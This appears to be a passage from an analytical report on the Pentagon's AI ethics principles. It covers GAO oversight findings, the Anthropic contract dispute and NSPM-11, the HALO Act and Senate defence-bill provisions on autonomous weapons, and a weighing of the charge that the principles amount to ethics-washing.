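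The survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025, EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reported. Its main results were mixed:

| Topic | Result among the ten |
|---|---|
| Project requirements aligned with the six tenets | Four officials said there were none |
| Continuous monitoring after deployment | Seven expected it; three did not know |
| Risks in operational use | Six had identified some; four had not |
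| Oversight bodies in official guidance | Nine had set them up or begun to |
| Oversight activities in official guidance | Seven had taken steps |

The answer about requirements is the most damaging. Engineers and contractors use requirements to learn what a system has to do, so a tenet left out of them may have little effect on the finished product. The answer about risks is easier to misread. A team that identified risks may simply have looked for them, so the four that found none are not obviously safer.

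These results cannot show how often the department breaks its principles. The auditors chose ten projects from 378 reported uses of AI, a total that officials thought was probably too low, and GAO cautioned against generalising from the ten. Some of the projects were at an early stage, Czyz told NPR, and most of the teams had taken at least first steps to follow the tenets. The survey also covered the tenets rather than the principles. A project could lack a written requirement for monitoring and still produce a reliable system that an operator can switch off.

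One answer directly concerned the traceability principle. Bot Mutiny reported an Air Force complaint that suppliers' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or other characteristics. A service that cannot see how a supplier built its model will struggle to meet that principle, even if its officers want to.

Weak implementation came before the new emphasis on speed. The council stopped meeting in late 2024, under the Biden administration, and the survey closed almost five months before Hegseth issued his memo. But a change under Hegseth may have made oversight harder. GAO noted that in August 2025 the department moved the AI office from direct supervision by the deputy secretary to the under secretary for research and engineering. Hegseth later told the same under secretary to set up the Barrier Removal Board, so one official now supervises both the office in charge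 of Responsible AI and the board that can waive its requirements.

GAO recommended that the department give the council a charter and address the staff shortage. The department agreed with both recommendations by email but had carried out neither by 22 October, NPR reported. GAO cannot force the department to act, and it suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to act on earlier AI recommendations that were also still open.

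### Limits set by contract

In 2020, Klare worried about getting contractors to comply with the principles. In early 2026, a contractor instead wanted stricter limits than the department did. Anthropic, whose Claude was the first commercial large language model cleared for classified networks, refused to let the department use its products for fully autonomous weapons or the mass surveillance of Americans, neither of which the five principles forbid.

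An outside supplier can insist on a limit in a contract, by refusing to sell or by suing, but has no such power over the principles. The department can, however, reject suppliers that set limits. On 27 February Hegseth ordered that Anthropic be labelled a "supply chain risk", and the department quickly reached a deal with OpenAI that allowed any lawful use. The administration then made its position a general rule in NSPM-11. *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (Freedberg, 2026) reports that agencies must end contracts with companies that try to restrict how the government uses their AI, with narrow waivers for pressing needs. Shanahan, by then retired, told Freedberg there was "absolutely no question" that the rule came from the Anthropic dispute.

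The waivers suggest that a supplier keeps some bargaining power if its product is hard to replace. The National Security Agency was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos model despite the dispute. This exception is narrow and depends on the market rather than on any ethical commitment by the department.

Anthropic challenged two government designations in parallel lawsuits. In August a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other, which was made under a different law. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear that case, Bot Mutiny reported.

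### Bills in Congress

A statute would bind the department in a way that a memorandum or a supplier cannot, because no secretary could repeal it and the Barrier Removal Board could not waive it. Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat from California, introduced the most direct attempt at such a law on 8 June 2026. The U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), or HALO Act (S. 4697), would require AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be consistent with the five principles and the 2022 Pathway.

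The bill refers to both documents "as in effect on January 1, 2025". If a later secretary weakened the principles, the legal standard would not change. The department would also have to publish any revision at least 30 days before it took effect.

Schiff's bill goes further than the principles in several places. It would make a named commander accountable for each engagement or class of engagements, however much the AI contributed, which comes close to restoring the responsibility for "outcomes" that the department deleted in 2020. It would replace "appropriate" judgment with the commander's "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control". It would also bring back the 2012 rule on lost radio links and extend it to autonomous weapons, but it would not ban those weapons.

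The Senate Armed Services Committee received the HALO Act but chose a different text. Its draft of the annual defence bill, completed on 10 June, largely follows a proposal by two other Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would write the directive's review process into law and keep "appropriate levels of human judgment" as the standard. It makes the standard clearer than the directive does by requiring human supervision, a way to stop the weapon, fail-safes for manual control and records of how the system selected targets. It would also forbid using AI to decide on a nuclear launch and set up a register of failures and near misses.

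The committee urged the department to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons. It also gave much of the checking to the department's operational test office, whose budget the Pentagon had proposed to cut by two-thirds.

The HALO Act would preserve the five principles themselves, whereas the committee's draft requires weapons to comply with "Department of Defense policy", which includes the principles only as long as the department keeps them.

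Neither text was law in the summer of 2026. The committee's draft had not reached the Senate floor when NOTUS reported on it in June. The House was working on its own version, which would require guidelines for AI that influences decisions on the use of force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The HALO Act will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

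## The charge of ethics-washing

Lucy Suchman's worry that the principles were "a bit of an ethics-washing project" appeared in a single sentence of a news story. PBS printed no explanation of it apart from her complaint about the word "appropriate". An accusation of ethics-washing may mean that an organisation wanted good publicity, that those who wrote its principles stood to gain from a lenient text, or that the organisation went on behaving as before. Each claim needs its own evidence, because one can be true without the others. For example, a department might publish principles to calm its critics and then follow them.

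### Project Maven and the department's motive

Project Maven was an early Pentagon effort to use algorithms to interpret aerial images from conflict zones. Klare described its aim as identifying suspected militants, possibly so that drones could kill them. Google was working on the project in 2018 when some 4,000 of its employees signed a petition asking it to stop. The company announced that it would not renew the contract and promised not to develop AI for weapons.

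Klare wrote that the department's leaders knew they needed Silicon Valley's talent to build advanced AI weapons and feared more of the resistance they had met at Google. In his account, they started the ethics study to show that they were committed to using AI ethically. He also saw the study as "a response of sorts" to the public campaign for a treaty against autonomous weapons. Klare did not quote any official who admitted to these motives, and as an arms control advocate he was not neutral.

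Even so, the Defense Innovation Board and the department confirmed much of his account. In its supporting document, the board gave four reasons why the department needed AI principles at that point. Two were to build trust in military AI, among the public and inside the department, and to repair relations with universities and companies, which the board thought had faltered over the previous thirty years. Shanahan, who had run Project Maven before he took over the Joint AI Center, said in February 2020 that the principles were helping to regain the technology industry's support. "There was a thirst for having this discussion," he told reporters, though he thought the "angst" was sometimes "a little hyped".

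Wanting the industry's trust does not make the principles insincere, and the department had other reasons for adopting them. The board also gave two other reasons, that nobody fully understood the consequences of military AI and that democracies were competing with authoritarian states to set its norms. In the defence authorization act for 2019, Congress had also told the department to develop ethical and legal policies on AI.

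The board gave an assurance that its principles were not designed to restrict the department's capabilities, but ethical principles that restrict nothing seem to have no purpose except publicity. The board probably did not mean the assurance literally, since its reliability principle discourages the department from using a system for tasks nobody has tested it on. More likely, it did not want to take any type of weapon away from the military. More than 20 generals, admirals and senior civilian officials had cross-examined the draft, and the board said their comments helped it avoid "compromising mission effectiveness".

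The board also passed over a ban on AI systems making life-and-death decisions, which might have done more for the department's image. Lazar suggested that such a ban could help the department win public trust, because the public seemed to support one. A board that cared only about publicity might have adopted it, but this board was apparently unwilling to give up a military option to gain the public trust it wanted.

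### What AI companies thought

The most direct evidence on whether the industry felt reassured comes from a doctoral thesis in law, Bowne's *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts* (2023). Bowne, who was serving in the US military, invited 370 American AI firms to take a survey about the Defense Department as a customer, and 111 completed it. He then interviewed 15 of the respondents, all senior managers, including seven chief executives.

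About 76 per cent of the firms at least somewhat agreed that they trusted the department to use AI ethically, and 8 per cent disagreed. When Bowne asked about lethal uses of their own products, 65 per cent were comfortable and 11 per cent were not. None of the 15 interviewees called the ethics of military AI an absolute "deal breaker", though one used that term for a contract clause that would give the government unlimited rights to the company's technology. However, several people from start-ups said their firms would not be comfortable supplying technology for lethal use even with a human in control.

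Bowne reported that some interviewees rejected the ethics-washing charge. In their view, the department, unlike a commercial customer, had legal obligations behind its principles and so had not adopted them merely to look ethical. But the law of war would bind the department even without AI principles, so these obligations do not show that the principles added anything.

Bowne's thesis also cannot show that the principles reassured anyone. Some interviewees did not know what the principles were, and Bowne surveyed the firms only once, so he could not tell whether trust had risen after February 2020. His sample leaned towards firms already willing to work with the military. About 77 per cent had performed a Defense Department contract, and a quarter earned at least 70 per cent of their revenue from such contracts.

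The larger problem is that Bowne questioned managers, whereas the Google protest came from employees. He concluded that a relatively small group at Google did not represent the industry's views. That may be true of the people who sign contracts, but his data are weak evidence about the engineers who might refuse the work. Bowne cites a separate survey in which technologists were significantly more comfortable with military AI that soldiers supervise than with fully autonomous systems.

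The thesis suggests that slow procurement and intellectual property disputes kept more firms away from the Pentagon than ethical concerns did. If so, the department may have overestimated how much a set of principles could ease its trouble with Silicon Valley.

### Who wrote the principles

The board wrote its principles partly in response to a revolt at Google, which the board's chair, Eric Schmidt, used to run. Schmidt gave the job to the board's science and technology subcommittee. Its members wrote the text with the board's staff and Heather Roff, an outside expert who had published on AI and ethics.

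In an interview with Hendrix (2021), in *AI and National Security*, Suchman pointed out that the same people kept reappearing in the Pentagon's AI initiatives. Schmidt, for example, chaired both the Defense Innovation Board and the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which reported to Congress and the president. She described a coalition between people who wanted to promote Silicon Valley and military officials "captured by the idea" that new technology would solve very old problems.

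Her accusation of a conflict of interest, however, was about the commission. She told Hendrix that its members came from large technology companies, defence and intelligence agencies, and universities with extensive Pentagon funding, and that they all had a "vested interest" in more spending on AI research. In her view, the commission had decided before it began its work that AI needed more investment.

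The argument partly applies to the board, because technology executives sat on it too. Their interest in the ethics study was less direct, since the principles awarded no money. But a company that hopes for military contracts benefits from principles loose enough to permit the work and respectable enough to reassure its staff.

There is little sign that this interest shaped the wording. Danny Hillis, a technology entrepreneur, persuaded the board to tighten the off-switch clause, but the department later removed both his change and the responsibility for "outcomes". The military's own lawyers did more to weaken the text than the technology executives did.

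Complaints about the board's make-up concerned ethnicity as well as members' employers. In the Defense Innovation Board's collected public comments, the consultant Monique Kuykendoll Quarterman objected that it appeared to have no members of Hispanic or African descent. She warned that leaving these groups out could do serious harm, and cited the failures of face recognition on minority faces.

The board also met experts behind closed doors at Harvard, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford. It planned a public session alongside each meeting but had to cancel the one at Harvard because a government shutdown had closed the office that publishes the legally required notice. The board named 38 people who attended the closed sessions, more than half of them from universities, and said several others had asked to remain anonymous. Its account does not include what each person said, so outsiders cannot check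 whose advice had the most influence.

### What the critics changed

The board's best defense against the charge of ethics-washing is the amount of work it did. Over 15 months it held two public listening sessions and consulted more than 100 experts, including human rights lawyers, arms control activists, retired four-star generals and prize-winning AI researchers. It received almost 200 pages of public comments. It also held a classified "red team" session, in which participants look for weaknesses in a plan, and an exercise that tested the principles against realistic scenarios and current intelligence about AI in warfare.

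The published comments came from only 17 submitters, and a few were advertising. Omnity, a data-analysis company, urged the board to meet with it and see its technology. A manager at Snap, the company behind Snapchat, sent a short story in which a military robot shoots the president in 2042.

But serious critics, including Suchman, Klare and Marta Kosmyna of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, attended closed sessions. So did Rebecca Crootof, a legal scholar whose article on accountability for autonomous weapons the board cited. The board noted that participants did not necessarily endorse the result, and Suchman's later remark shows that she did not.

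Klare thought each of the five principles responded to concerns participants had raised. The Google protesters, for instance, had complained about bias in software that identifies targets, and the board made bias the subject of its second principle. Critics therefore had some influence over which topics the principles covered. The following table compares more specific requests from the Arms Control Association, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and Lazar with what the board wrote.

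| Request | Board's text |
|---|---|
| Arms Control Association: never let AI decide to launch a nuclear attack | No rule; a footnote said that Shanahan and a former deputy secretary personally opposed such systems |
| Arms Control Association: propose talks on a binding treaty immediately | A recommendation to study "positive-sum commitments between nations" |
| ICRC: limit an autonomous weapon's tasks, targets, surroundings and operating time | A "well-defined domain of use" for every AI system |
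| Lazar: adopt AI only if its benefits clearly justify the moral risks and no safer option offers similar benefits | A recommendation to classify uses of AI by risk |
| Lazar: do not assume that civilian ideas of fairness apply in war | "Equitable" instead of "fair" |

The board came closest to its critics' positions when they asked for better procedures or more careful concepts, but it rejected or weakened their requests for firm limits. Even where they agreed, this does not prove that the critics influenced the board. The board said it avoided the word "fair" because the military wants an unfair advantage over its enemies, which differs somewhat from Lazar's reasoning. He had argued that armies routinely make discriminatory judgments in war, such as treating men of military age as suspect, and that civilians in war zones face much worse dangers than biased software.

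Lazar was also a milder critic than his proposals might suggest. He saw nothing intrinsically wrong with autonomous weapons, because he thought military units and their commanders already had clear structures of accountability. Independent ethical advice could therefore have led the board to refuse to ban such weapons, without any influence from the Pentagon or the technology industry.

Suchman had less effect on the Defense Innovation Board's language. She told Hendrix that she had spoken at one of the board's public meetings about two meanings of "precision". A missile can hit the chosen spot precisely even when the people who chose it were badly mistaken about who was there. The board nevertheless praised the department's spending on "more precise and accurate weapons that reduce civilian casualties" in its main report, without mentioning the distinction.

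### Whether conduct changed

The principles did not at first slow the department's adoption of AI. When Esper adopted them, he said that the United States had to "accelerate the adoption of AI" to prevail on future battlefields. In the same month the department requested $800 million for the Joint AI Center and Project Maven, as Klare reported in May 2020. Maven, which had provoked the Google protest, continued with other contractors. Klare wrote that purchases of AI weapons seemed to be "advancing at top speed".

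Speed alone does not prove ethics-washing, because the board never proposed to stop Maven or to buy fewer AI weapons. A better test is whether officials now do anything they would not have done without the principles. They do in at least one case: the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 makes consistency with the principles a condition of approval for certain weapons. But two facts support the charge. The GAO found that several projects had no requirements matching the principles, and the January 2026 memo gives officials the power to waive such requirements.

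Of the three claims, the one about motive has the best support, provided it means that improving its reputation was one of the department's aims. The conflict of interest was real, but nobody has shown that it changed the text. The claim that conduct would not change was too strong, although the changes so far are modest and a later secretary could undo them. Suchman said only that she worried about "a bit of" ethics-washing, and the evidence supports that concern better than it supports calling the whole project a sham.
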